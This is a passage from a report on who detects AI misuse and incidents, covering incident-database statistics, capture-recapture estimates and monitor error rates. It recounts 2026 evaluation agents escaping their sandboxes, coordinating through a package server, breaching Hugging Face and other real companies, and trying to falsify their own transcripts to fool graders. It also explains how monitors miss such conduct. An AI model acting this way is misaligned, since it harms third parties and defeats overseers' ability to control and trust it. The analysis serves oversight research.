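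A team that can examine 200 reports a day will need 15 days to check 3,000 false ones, and genuine reports will wait in the same queue. The sensible defence is not to act automatically on the number of complaints. Repeating one accusation a thousand times adds little evidence, but it is strong evidence when a thousand people each point to a different Grok image. Providers can also prioritise reports that they can confirm from their own records, because a forged screenshot won't match those records.

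A provider that insists on details it can confirm will turn away some of the honest victims the reporting channel is meant to serve. A person who lost money to a fake lawyer on Telegram, for example, may have no session identifier and only a few deleted messages.

### Reports that arrive after the damage

Scammers work to delay complaints. The fake lawyers used ChatGPT to produce confidentiality agreements meant to stop victims from seeking help, and the operation that WhatsApp reported told its targets to keep conversations secret. A third scheme, a fake dating service aimed at Indonesian men, apparently blocked each victim once he had paid as much as he could. A victim may not be certain of the fraud until then, when a complaint can protect only other people's money.

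Other companies are better placed to report early. A messaging service can notice one group of accounts contacting many strangers and pass on a lead before most of those strangers lose their savings.

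## Who finds incidents first, by the counts

Single cases can support almost any view of who finds incidents first. METR noticed the theft of its own key, users of X noticed what people were doing with Grok, and Anthropic noticed GTG-1002. Counts of many incidents should be better evidence, but two of the main ones differ widely. Companies' internal monitoring found 5% of the incidents in a sample of public AI incidents, while automated monitors found 62% of those in Microsoft's own records of incidents in its generative AI services. The two counts cover different kinds of incident, and neither is much of a guide to who finds misuse first.

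### The 5% figure

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, got the low figure by studying 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures and harms. Internal monitoring detected 24 of the incidents. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits revealed the other 456.

The sample leaves out most of what a misuse team looks for. Mumtaz and colleagues narrowed 1,365 records in stages. One stage removed malicious misuse and pure misinformation, cutting the sample from 1,123 incidents to 568, and a later one removed scams and impersonation. We therefore can't use the 5% to infer who tends to notice a spy using Claude or a scammer using ChatGPT.

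The coding was also automated. Software searched the reports and the database's own labels for evidence of things like monitoring, recalls and notifications, and the researchers leave checking the results against experts' judgements to future work. News reports can also be wrong about who found a problem first, because a journalist may not know that an engineer had spotted it earlier.

The database's most serious limit is that it contains only incidents that became public. If a company notices and fixes a fault quickly, there may never be a report to collect. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that this may inflate the share of incidents that outsiders found.

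### A compliance gap that is partly built in

In the same study, 21 of the 24 incidents that companies detected themselves (87.5%) showed at least partial compliance with Article 72 of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to keep monitoring them after release. Among the remaining incidents, about 24 of 456 (5.3%) did. This difference could easily be used to argue for internal monitoring.

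The researchers scored compliance with Article 72 partly by how the incident had been detected and partly by a search for words related to monitoring. Detection by internal monitoring therefore counted as evidence of compliance, so any correlation between the two is partly a result of the scoring method.

The overlap doesn't explain everything, since three of the 24 still failed. A statistical test showed that the gap was very unlikely to be due to chance, but it can't show whether the scoring itself created the link. The study's other comparison, which uses a voluntary framework from the US standards institute NIST, is less affected by this problem because most of its scoring concerns what a company did after an incident, such as correcting or withdrawing the system. The gap there was much smaller, at 95.8% against 58.1%.

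Mumtaz and colleagues point out that even that smaller gap may have another cause, because companies that monitor their systems may be better run in general. They still suggest that internal monitoring may be the most effective step available. They may well be right, but 24 incidents scored this way are weak evidence for it.

### Microsoft's own records

A company's internal records include incidents that journalists don't know about. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses data from Microsoft's incident system. It compares hundreds of thousands of incidents in the company's generative AI services, such as Azure OpenAI, between June 2020 and February 2024 with incidents in its other cloud services.

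| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incidents that people reported | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| Incidents that monitors reported | 61.7% | 86.3% |
| False alarms among monitors' reports | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| False alarms among people's reports | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| Distinct monitors per 100 incidents that monitors reported | 25.9 | 74.4 |

The 38.3% of incidents found by people includes those found by Microsoft's engineers as well as its customers, so it isn't the share found by outsiders. Sidhu and colleagues interpret the figure as a sign of gaps in automated monitoring, which is a safer reading.

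The false alarm figures are shares of the reports, so subtracting them from 100% gives the precision. Microsoft's monitors had a precision of 89% on generative AI and 96% elsewhere. Either figure would be remarkably high for a monitor looking for rare misuse.

Yan and colleagues give several reasons why people had to find so many of the AI incidents. Nearly half of the AI services (45.9%) were still in development or preview. Many of the monitors were adapted from tools Microsoft had built for other kinds of service. The monitors were also less varied, with each detecting about four incidents, compared with 1.3 in other services. Some faults are also hard for monitors to detect. When a model runs normally but gives a useless answer, it is often the user who notices.

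They blame the false alarms mainly on monitors that were too sensitive. One of Microsoft's monitors, for example, raises a serious incident if more than 4% of a service's calls fail within an hour. Lowering that threshold would catch smaller faults but would also send engineers to investigate more false alarms.

These incidents were mostly reliability faults. Of the serious incidents the researchers examined closely, 49.8% involved poor performance, 35.7% involved failed deployments and 14.5% involved bad output. The last group included malfunctions in the filters that block harmful content, at 3.8% of the total. Misuse was rare. In one example, a malicious user got round a limit on the size of requests, and engineers blocked the account.

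Monitors would probably find a smaller share of incidents first if Microsoft's records were about misuse, because software can count a failing server's errors more easily than it can recognise misuse. The study can't show how much smaller that share would be.

The data are also old, ending eleven months after the release of GPT-4, when many of these services were new. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) covers 156 serious incidents at Microsoft between April and June 2025. Automated alerts caught 115 of them (74%) before a customer reported them. That may reflect better monitoring or a narrower sample, since the later study covered only serious incidents in the systems that run the models. Most of these incidents were again reliability faults, such as timeouts and crashes.

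### How publication changes the count

Suppose there are 1,000 incidents, of which companies find 700 themselves and outsiders find 300. A company has little reason to announce a problem it has already fixed, so only 5% of its finds become public. Outsiders are often victims or journalists, and 80% of their finds become public. The numbers are invented, but they show what happens to the record:

- 5% of 700 is 35 incidents.
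- 80% of 300 is 240 incidents.
- The public record holds 275 incidents, of which companies found 35, or 13%.

Companies found 70% of the incidents, and a researcher who counted every public case correctly would still report 13%.

The same arithmetic can be used to estimate the share of all incidents that companies find from their share of the public ones. In the example, an incident that outsiders find is 16 times as likely to become public as one that a company finds. If that were also true of the AI Incident Database, each of the 24 incidents in the sample that were found internally would stand for 16 times as many incidents as each of the 456 others. The table shows the share of all incidents that the sample's 5% would then imply, along with the shares under some other assumptions.

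| How much likelier outsiders' finds are to become public | Share that companies really found |
| --- | --- |
| Equally likely | 5% |
| 5 times | 21% |
| 16 times | 46% |
| 50 times | 72% |

Nobody has measured the ratio for AI incidents, so the 5% is consistent with companies finding either a small minority or a large majority of incidents.

Some direct evidence shows that a public database can track events poorly. California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report collisions within ten days, whether or not anyone writes about them. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared those reports with the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The database gained zero to four incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions a month.

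The difference in size is partly reasonable, because a minor scrape may not deserve a database entry. The bigger problem is that the monthly numbers of collisions and database entries were only weakly correlated (0.123), so collisions accounted for only about 1.5% of the variation in entries. Abraham and colleagues also shifted one series by up to six months, in case the news was late, and found no significant match.

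News coverage is the likely reason. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of AI systems' covert misbehaviour, points out that incident databases draw heavily on news stories and so favour cases that are novel, upsetting or clearly harmful. Technical incidents in which nobody died are less likely to be included. Other collections have different biases. The largest block of records in *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which collects failures of AI agents, came from one independent research site. Companies with well-developed disclosure programmes are also more visible in the registry, so greater openness can make a company look worse.

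Companies rarely disclose AI incidents in the documents they file for investors. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) checked 1,901 AI incidents against the filings of companies registered with the US securities regulator. The companies had reported only 33 of them (1.7%). This figure measures disclosure rather than detection, because a company may know about an incident and decide that it wouldn't matter to investors. The study also leaves out private companies such as OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet, Google's parent.

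Providers' own threat reports err the other way, overstating the share of incidents that providers find themselves. Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts, for example, could include only people Anthropic had caught. A provider can't write up an operation it never noticed, and it may leave out how an investigation began. If a provider published 50 of its own finds from the 1,000 invented incidents, and five cases that began with a tip, it would appear to have found 91% of incidents itself, compared with 13% in the public database. Both figures would be accurate for the cases each source contained.

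### How ordinary breaches come to light

Computer security has a longer record than AI of counting who finds incidents. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) uses the firm's investigations of targeted attacks in 2025, so its cases come from clients rather than newspapers. Those investigations took more than 500,000 hours, according to Kutscher's *M-Trends 2026* (2026).

| How the organisation learned of the breach | All cases, 2024 | All cases, 2025 | Ransomware cases, 2025 |
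| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Found it internally | 43% | 52% | 41% |
| An outside body told it | 43% | 34% | 15% |
| The attacker told it | 14% | 14% | 44% |

Ransomware gangs have to announce themselves to get paid, whereas someone who steals access to a model usually doesn't want the owner to notice. Excluding the breaches that attackers announced, organisations found about 60% of the 2025 breaches themselves.

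Intruders spent a median of 14 days inside a network before detection, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Korean operatives holding IT jobs at companies. The thief in the METR case went undetected for about a week longer than the overall median.

The median intrusion had lasted nine days when the organisation found it itself and 25 days when an outsider reported it. Outsiders can be first to report only those intrusions that the organisation hasn't already found, so the ones they report will tend to be older even if outsiders are just as alert. The 16-day difference is therefore not a reliable measure of the benefit of internal monitoring.

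Mandiant's cases aren't a random sample either. They leave out small intrusions that companies handle themselves and intrusions that companies never notice. The length of an intrusion can also be hard to establish. Kutscher says that attackers using one hidden program, BRICKSTORM, stayed in networks for nearly 400 days, while many organisations keep logs for only 90. By the time anyone investigates, the evidence of how the attackers got in is gone.

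The comparison is most useful for stolen keys and break-ins at AI companies, because these are ordinary breaches. Given the comparison, it is hard to believe that companies find only 5% of them. The comparison is less useful for misuse, where the provider holds the evidence but someone else suffers the harm. A company with missing files has a reason to look for an intruder, but a provider has no similar reason to investigate a customer who pays and causes it no trouble.

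### Estimating the total from two lists

Working out who finds most incidents requires an estimate of how many there are, including those nobody has found. Ecologists have a similar problem counting fish, and they use a method called capture-recapture. They catch some fish, mark them, release them and later catch a second batch. The share of marked fish in the second batch indicates what share of the population they caught the first time.

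Suppose a provider lists 200 incidents involving its models, outsiders independently list 100, and 20 appear on both lists. The provider found 20 of the outsiders' 100, so it seems to find about a fifth of incidents. If its 200 are a fifth of the total, there are 1,000:

total = 200 × 100 / 20 = 1,000

The two lists contain 280 different incidents, so 720 are on neither. That number can also be calculated directly. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines*, which used official and church records to estimate how many deaths had gone unrecorded, multiplies the cases found only on one list by those found only on the other, then divides by those on both:

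missing = 180 × 80 / 20 = 720

In this example the provider found 20% of all incidents and outsiders found 10%. Comparing the two lists would have shown only that the provider's was twice as long. The lists would also need dates to show who was first, because one party may have found an incident on both lists months before the other did.

With only 20 shared incidents, the estimate is rough. Chapman's formula, a standard correction for small numbers, adds one to each count before dividing and subtracts one at the end. It gives a total of about 966, with a 95% interval from roughly 630 to 1,310. Although this interval is wide, it is more informative than the known minimum of 280.

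### When the estimate fails

The calculation works only if being on one list doesn't change an incident's chance of being on the other, both lists cover the same kinds of incident, and someone correctly matches the incidents that appear on both. In each row below, the true total is 1,000.

| What happens | Provider's list | Outsiders' list | On both | Estimated total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
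| The lists are independent | 200 | 100 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Outsiders tell the provider about 20 more incidents | 220 | 100 | 40 | 550 |
| Both find conspicuous incidents more easily | 200 | 100 | 40 | 500 |
| The matching misses five shared incidents | 200 | 100 | 15 | 1,333 |

Tips are a particular problem because AI companies share them routinely. When WhatsApp gave OpenAI the lead on the Cambodian scam, the case would have gone on both companies' lists even though OpenAI hadn't found it independently. Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, call such cases "precaptured". A provider could leave cases it learned about from tips off its list for this calculation, although it might have later found some of them itself.

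The result in the third row can occur without any contact between the two parties. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 incidents are conspicuous, and the provider finds 60% of those while outsiders find 30%. Of the 800 quieter ones, the provider finds 10% and outsiders find 5%. The lists still contain 200 and 100 incidents, but they share 40 instead of 20 because conspicuous incidents make up most of both lists. The estimate is half the true total, and most of the incidents it misses are quiet ones, which are the hardest to find by any other means.

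The estimate can also be too high. If the provider mainly finds misuse in private conversations and outsiders mainly find harm in public, the two lists will share too few incidents. Including scams run on open-weight models in the outsiders' list would also raise the estimate, since the provider could not have seen them. These scams are difficult to remove because victims seldom know which model a scammer used.

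Matching reports of the same incident involves a lot of judgement. A provider might record a spying campaign as one incident while its 20 victims each report one. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that the main public databases also disagree on what to include. The AI Incident Database counts alleged harms and near harms as incidents, whereas the OECD records hazards separately.

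When Allmendinger and colleagues combined three databases, they looked for records with similar wording and dates within 45 days of each other, then had a language model decide which described the same incident. They told it to keep records separate if it was unsure, because wrongly merging two records loses an incident, while missing a match only leaves a duplicate. That rule is sensible for building a database, but in a two-list estimate it would raise the total, as in the last row of the table.

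A third list can help reveal dependence between the first two, but it doesn't guarantee a good estimate. Jones and colleagues used lists of people in drug treatment, people arrested for drug possession and people on probation to estimate the number of problem drug users in England. The lists contained 192,551 people. Four statistical models fitted the data perfectly, but their estimates of the total ranged from 288,000 to 927,000. Choosing between them required knowing how the police, courts and clinics referred people to each other, and the data didn't include that information.

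In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) tested a related method on AI agents whose true number of actions was known. Theodoro replayed recorded agent sessions and repeatedly shut down the software that delivered the logs, so that some actions went unrecorded. The estimate combined two activity logs with a record of what the agents had changed by the end. Its 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of the 277 runs that remained after Theodoro excluded 23 for technical faults.

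When calculated from the activity logs alone, the interval contained the true value in only 10 of the same 277 runs. The same shutdowns had damaged both logs, so their agreement was weak evidence about what both had missed. In a separate simulation, the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that the third record couldn't show. The interval then contained the true value only 19% of the time but was barely wider than before, so a reader would have had no warning that it was unreliable.

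The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor are a poor choice for the two lists because both rely heavily on the news, so an incident missing from one is likely to be missing from the other. It would be much better to compare either one with the provider's internal records. But *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that outsiders can't analyse such records while developers keep them private. A fair comparison would also require the provider to finalise its list, with the date and origin of each discovery, before seeing what outsiders had found.

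## Whether rare incidents can be found in very large logs

Suppose a service handles 100 million conversations, of which 1,000 are malicious. A monitor catches 90% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest. Fewer than one flag in a hundred is then real. If a second review keeps 95% of the real cases it receives and 1% of the false ones, nearly half of the remaining flags are real:

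| | Real cases | False alarms | Total flags | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After the first monitor | 900 | 99,999 | 100,899 | 0.9% |
| After the second review | 855 | 1,000 | 1,855 | 46% |

At five minutes per flag, one person would need about 1,050 eight-hour days to read the first monitor's output, and 19 days to read the flags that remain after the second review. The second review also increases the number of malicious conversations missed from 100 to 145. A single monitor could match the precision of the two stages together only if it wrongly flagged about one harmless conversation in 100,000.

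Rarity alone therefore doesn't make the search hopeless, but the result depends heavily on the second review clearing 99% of the false alarms, and that figure is the most likely to be wrong.

### When both reviews make the same mistake

The harmless conversations that reach the second review are the ones that look most like attacks, so an error rate measured on ordinary traffic will be too low. Suppose a tenth of the false alarms come from security professionals testing their own systems, and the second review wrongly keeps 30% of those instead of 1%. About 3,900 false alarms then get through, and precision falls from 46% to 18%.

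Human reviewers can also dismiss real cases. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives an example involving training environments, the practice tasks on which a model learns. Automated monitors correctly flagged some as faulty, but reviewers judged the flags to be false positives, and the faulty tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

If two monitors each read every conversation and each misses 10% of the 1,000 malicious ones, only about 10 escape both, provided the monitors' errors are unrelated. If both miss conversations that use the same cover story, up to 100 escape. A second monitor therefore adds most when it uses different evidence, such as network traffic instead of the conversation.

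### Who first noticed OpenAI's models inside Hugging Face

In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into real companies' systems. All of these intrusions happened during cybersecurity evaluations, not in released products. OpenAI and Anthropic had turned off safeguards that are in the versions their customers use.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion into its systems, but it didn't know whose models were responsible. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the models broke in on Saturday, July 11, and Hugging Face shut them out two days later. By then they had run code on 41 of its production workers (the processes that handle datasets) and downloaded four private code repositories.

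Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a system that uses a language model to search security records for related signals with detecting the incident. The company then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the records were full of attack commands, so it ran an open-weight model on its own machines.

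Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. On July 20, OpenAI found evidence that its agents might have carried out the intrusion.

It had received several warnings before then. The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. They were supposed to work in isolation and without the internet, but all of them could use Artifactory, a server that supplied software packages. They left messages for one another on it, and exploited flaws in it to get online. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and also saw forbidden internet access. Three alerts followed:

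| Date | What raised the alert | How OpenAI responded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 27 | A scan of the research network for ways into other machines | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board. On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | Artifactory had gone down under the agents' heavy use | Responders found that agents had gained administrator access. They rebuilt the server, and cyber tests resumed on July 7 |
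| July 19 | Unusual requests involving identities and permissions | Responders began stopping the test that day and found the link to Hugging Face the next |

The June 27 alert was a true alarm, and two weeks before the break-in it reached people who could have stopped the test. They identified the source, but the activity probably looked less serious than it was because hacking is expected in a hacking test. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't appreciate the significance of the message board.

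The July 19 alert came from agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, so it wasn't about Hugging Face either. While investigating, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and the name of OpenAI's server appeared in Hugging Face's own investigation. According to The Decoder, at least a week passed between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI realising that its models were behind the hack. Counting from the internet access in May, it was nearly eight weeks.

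### Anthropic's search of its own records

After OpenAI disclosed the intrusion on July 21, Anthropic searched its own transcripts, the stored records of a model's inputs, outputs and actions in each session. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search began on July 23 and had found three incidents by the following day. The review covered 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and the earliest incidents dated from April.

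In all three incidents, Claude was playing capture the flag, an exercise in breaking into a practice machine to retrieve hidden information. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an environment built by Irregular, an outside testing company, gave it access.

- Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag, then discovered a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. In four separate runs, it attacked that company. It obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of data.
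- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and Claude used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.
- An internal research model couldn't reach its target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised that the company was real.

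Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. PyPI's automated security systems had detected and removed the malicious package within an hour, but that didn't lead anyone to Anthropic.

Anthropic had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts because it wanted to disclose quickly, and the agent missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the gap in August while gathering transcripts for METR to review. The missed runs included a fourth incident, from January, which nobody at Anthropic had noticed for about seven months. In that incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried eight times to abandon the task. When that failed, it broke into someone else's machine and read one person's personal information.

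Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%). Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others of similar or worse severity. This result doesn't rule out milder cases, such as the visa forms that a model submitted to a live government website.

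The intrusions were far rarer in the wider search. The last column shows how many false alarms the monitor from the opening example would have raised in each:

| Search | Transcripts | Runs with an intrusion | Frequency | False alarms at 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July | 141,006 | 6 | 1 in 23,500 | 141 |
| Wider search | 481 million | 7 | 1 in 69 million | 481,000 |

Searching only selected logs made the incidents almost 3,000 times as common among the records searched, which helped more than any plausible improvement to the monitor could have. Narrowing the search also led Anthropic to miss the January case, because a narrow search can find incidents only in the records the searcher knows to include.

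### What Meta and Google have disclosed

Less is public about how Meta and Google found their models' intrusions. Meta confirmed its case on August 5, two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. A spokesperson quoted by Willison (2026) said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given Meta's model Muse Spark internet access, and the model exploited a flaw in another company's systems. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was still investigating and would publish a full retrospective. The timing fits a search prompted by the earlier cases but doesn't prove that there was one.

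Google's case became public in September, when the Wall Street Journal reported that Gemini had broken into three companies' servers in May, again during a test that Irregular ran. Google confirmed the report. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, adds that the model reportedly took no information from the servers. TechSpot, in the headline of *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026), accuses Google of keeping the incident quiet for months. If that is right, Google may have detected the incident long before the public learned of it, but the date of the news report doesn't show when or how.

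### Which monitors would have caught the intrusions

Anthropic later tested several of its monitors on the first three incidents. Its new live monitor, which blocks attempts to escape a test environment, caught the behaviour reliably. Anthropic built that monitor in response to these incidents, so the result is weaker evidence than catching something unfamiliar would be.

The cyber classifiers for Claude Fable 5, which check for misuse by customers, would have blocked all three incidents. They triggered within the first 7,000 tokens of the instructions, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise. When Anthropic tested similar classifiers on the models' actions alone, the classifiers flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript, including many from before the model reached the internet. They would have stopped the intrusions by stopping the whole test. Anthropic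 doesn't use them in cyber evaluations because almost any legitimate run could set them off.

Claude Code's auto mode, which checks an agent's actions before they run, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. Anthropic suggests that the internal research model's run looked unusually like a normal exercise, which the monitor was instructed to allow. Another monitor, which reads stored transcripts, would have caught two of the incidents but probably missed the third because the model's reasoning misled it.

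OpenAI reports a similar result for the monitor it now uses to read models' reasoning. If the monitor had been running in July, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The team could then have prevented the breach by stopping the test, though on-call staff had declined to do so in June.

### Known patterns and unfamiliar ones

Anthropic learned from OpenAI's disclosure to check whether a model in a supposedly sealed test had reached the internet. It then found three incidents in about a day, the earliest of which had been in its records for roughly three months.

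An easy-to-run rule, such as a search for public web addresses, can often find a known pattern. No such rule exists for an unfamiliar problem, so somebody has to notice an odd record and then work out that it matters.

OpenAI's alerts show how hard the second part is. Ordinary security and reliability tools produced all three alerts, and none of these tools was designed to detect agents that had organised themselves through a package server. The tools detected side effects, such as a network scan and a crashed server. People had to infer the rest, and for more than three weeks after the first alert they did not fully understand what was happening.

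The arithmetic at the start of this section also applies to general monitoring for oddities, since most odd records are harmless. Looking hardest where trouble is likely improves the odds. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to appear there as one that some model had solved. In three of Anthropic's four incidents, too, the model had failed to reach its target or find the flag before it attacked a real system. A developer could scrutinize stuck agents more closely, even without knowing in advance what they will try.

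### Stored logs and live alarms

Before July, Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the runs had finished, although it monitored some high-risk tests live. If a company samples 5% of its transcripts, it has a 5% chance of including an incident confined to a single run. Even reviewing every transcript would be too late to prevent an intrusion during a run if the review began after the run ended.

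A live alarm would have had plenty of time to work. Anthropic's runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Mythos 5 reached the internet at about its 30th action and published the malicious package at about its 1,400th, so an alarm for unexpected internet access could have stopped the run long before anyone installed the package. OpenAI's agents went from running code on one Hugging Face worker to controlling several groups of machines in less than 13 hours, so a daily review could easily have come too late.

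Anthropic's new live monitor blocks the suspicious action, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitor finding something concerning. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The June test continued because of uncertainty that would be a reason to stop it under OpenAI's rule.

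Such a rule suits evaluations better than customer services. Wrongly stopping a test wastes some computing time, but a live filter with a 0.1% error rate would interrupt about 100,000 harmless conversations in the opening example, and there would be no time for a careful second review. A search of stored logs interrupts nobody, so reviewers can take weeks to examine the same cases. The developer can also search the logs again when someone discovers a new kind of incident, as Anthropic did.

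Stored logs can be misleading. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI's agents had researched how to falsify their own transcripts, hoping to deceive the program that scored the test. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent had succeeded on a small scale, for instance by running a different command from the one that appeared. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. Both statements could be true if the agents changed what a command did without changing the record of it. A reviewer would then have to compare the transcript with other evidence, such as network records, to discover what had happened.

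### Measuring what monitors miss

Anthropic's wider search found all four incidents it already knew about, which is a useful but weak check. By the same reasoning as for clean test results, finding four out of four is compatible with a search that misses up to about 53% of all incidents. The test was also easy, because Anthropic designed the search with those four incidents in mind.

Reading a random sample of the unflagged conversations would hardly help. In the opening example, the first monitor leaves 100 malicious conversations among nearly 100 million unflagged ones. Someone who read 10,000 unflagged conversations would have about a 1% chance of finding a malicious one.

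Planted test cases are far more efficient. A company can add, say, 300 made-up incidents to its logs and count how many its monitors find. If they find 270, the detection rate is about 90%, with a 95% margin of error of roughly three percentage points. Dismissed alarms were part of the problem at both OpenAI and Anthropic, so the test should also cover the human reviewers, who should not be told which cases are planted.

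As with tests before release, the result applies only to the kinds of incident that somebody thought of. The test would be better if people outside the monitoring team wrote the cases and kept the details from those who build the monitors. Even then, invented incidents may be easier to spot than real ones.

Independent reviewers can look for incidents that neither the company nor its test writers thought of. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face intrusion. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, and estimated that around 1,200 agents had used the message board and around 700 had joined the attack.

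Their review also shows how difficult this work is. The first datasets OpenAI supplied were incomplete. After the reviewers raised the problem, OpenAI provided a fuller set, but a small fraction of the relevant activity was still missing. The three reviewers could not read all the text, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They mostly studied July 7 to 13. OpenAI's own investigation was outside their remit, so the account of who received which alert, and what they did about it, is still OpenAI's own.

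METR's agreement with Anthropic comes closer to what is needed to measure missed incidents. It gives METR access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the known intrusions, so METR could check whether Anthropic's searches missed anything else. The initial term was eight weeks, with an option to extend. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published its findings.

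Outsiders may not see all the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI speeds up the company's research, METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. A count of missed incidents should be easier to publish, because it would reveal much less about how Anthropic builds its models.

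## Which party can see an incident, and whom it must tell

In July 2026, Hugging Face knew that someone had broken into its systems, and OpenAI had the transcripts of the agents responsible, but about a week passed before anyone connected the two. In many AI incidents, different parties hold different parts of the evidence, and who holds which part depends on the kind of incident.

In the table, "yes" means a party can usually recognise the incident from its own records if it looks. "Partly" means it has some evidence but would probably need another party's evidence to make sense of it.

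| Incident | Provider | Cloud host | Deployer | Victim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stolen key | Partly: the thief's requests | Partly: a jump in the bill | Yes: usage its staff can't explain | Usually the deployer itself |
| Fraud with a hosted model | Yes: the drafting | No | Usually none involved | Partly: the loss, but not the model |
| Manipulated company assistant | Partly: the text the model received | Partly: odd network traffic | Yes: what the assistant opened and sent | Seldom |
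| Hijacked self-hosted model | No | Partly: extra computing and traffic | Yes, if it keeps logs | Partly: attacks coming from the machine |
| Campaign using several models | Partly: its own share | Seldom | Usually none involved | Partly: the finished posts or messages |

### How the evidence divides

When a key is stolen, only the owner can check whether unusual usage matches what its staff had planned. The provider can look for a change in the account's behaviour, but only if it has kept enough earlier traffic for comparison. Anthropic gives this as one reason for retaining data from its strongest models. If the thief uses the key to attack other companies, those companies may find an intruder in their systems but no sign of the key.

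The "yes" in the provider's column slightly overstates how well the provider can detect fraud. A request to translate an affectionate message looks the same whether the writer is sincere or works in a scam compound. Scammers also do much of their work with other tools, as Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) notes. The cloud host can see almost nothing, because a scam adds very little computing to a service with millions of users.

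In an attack like EchoLeak on a company's AI assistant, the model's provider receives the text of the malicious email along with everything else the assistant retrieved, so a classifier might spot the attacker's instructions. The deployer is better placed, since it can record which files the assistant opened and where the information went, and can cut off the assistant's access to email itself. The people whose data leaked may be the deployer's customers, who are unlikely to find out until someone tells them.

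The developer of an open-weight model can't see the prompts people give to downloaded copies. Account records and bans are part of the service around a model, so they don't come with the weights. The developer can publish a classifier with the model, but whoever runs the model can leave it off. If someone hijacks a machine running the model, only the machine's owner and the cloud host are in a position to notice. But when a cloud company sells access to an open model as a service, it receives the prompts and can monitor them as any provider would.

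When a campaign uses several models, each provider sees only part of it. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign against Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). The same user also had ChatGPT polish reports on covert operations. Those reports showed OpenAI far more than the activity on its own product. A more careful user would not have shared them, and OpenAI would have seen only the refused request, without knowing whether the campaign went ahead.

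### What eleven developers promise to do

Published safety frameworks give some idea of which gaps companies plan to cover. In Sidhu and colleagues' survey of eleven developers' frameworks, six describe a channel for reporting problems, four describe a way for employees to escalate concerns, and about half set out a dedicated process for responding to incidents and investigating them.

Only two frameworks, from Microsoft and the chipmaker NVIDIA, describe ways to help other parties monitor or trace a model's output after it leaves the developer. Microsoft offers customers tools for monitoring the applications they build. According to NVIDIA's framework, its models embed a watermark, a hidden pattern that software can detect later, in what they generate. A fraud victim's bank could use a watermark to identify which company's model wrote a message, but not who requested it. Rewriting or translating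 the text can remove the watermark.

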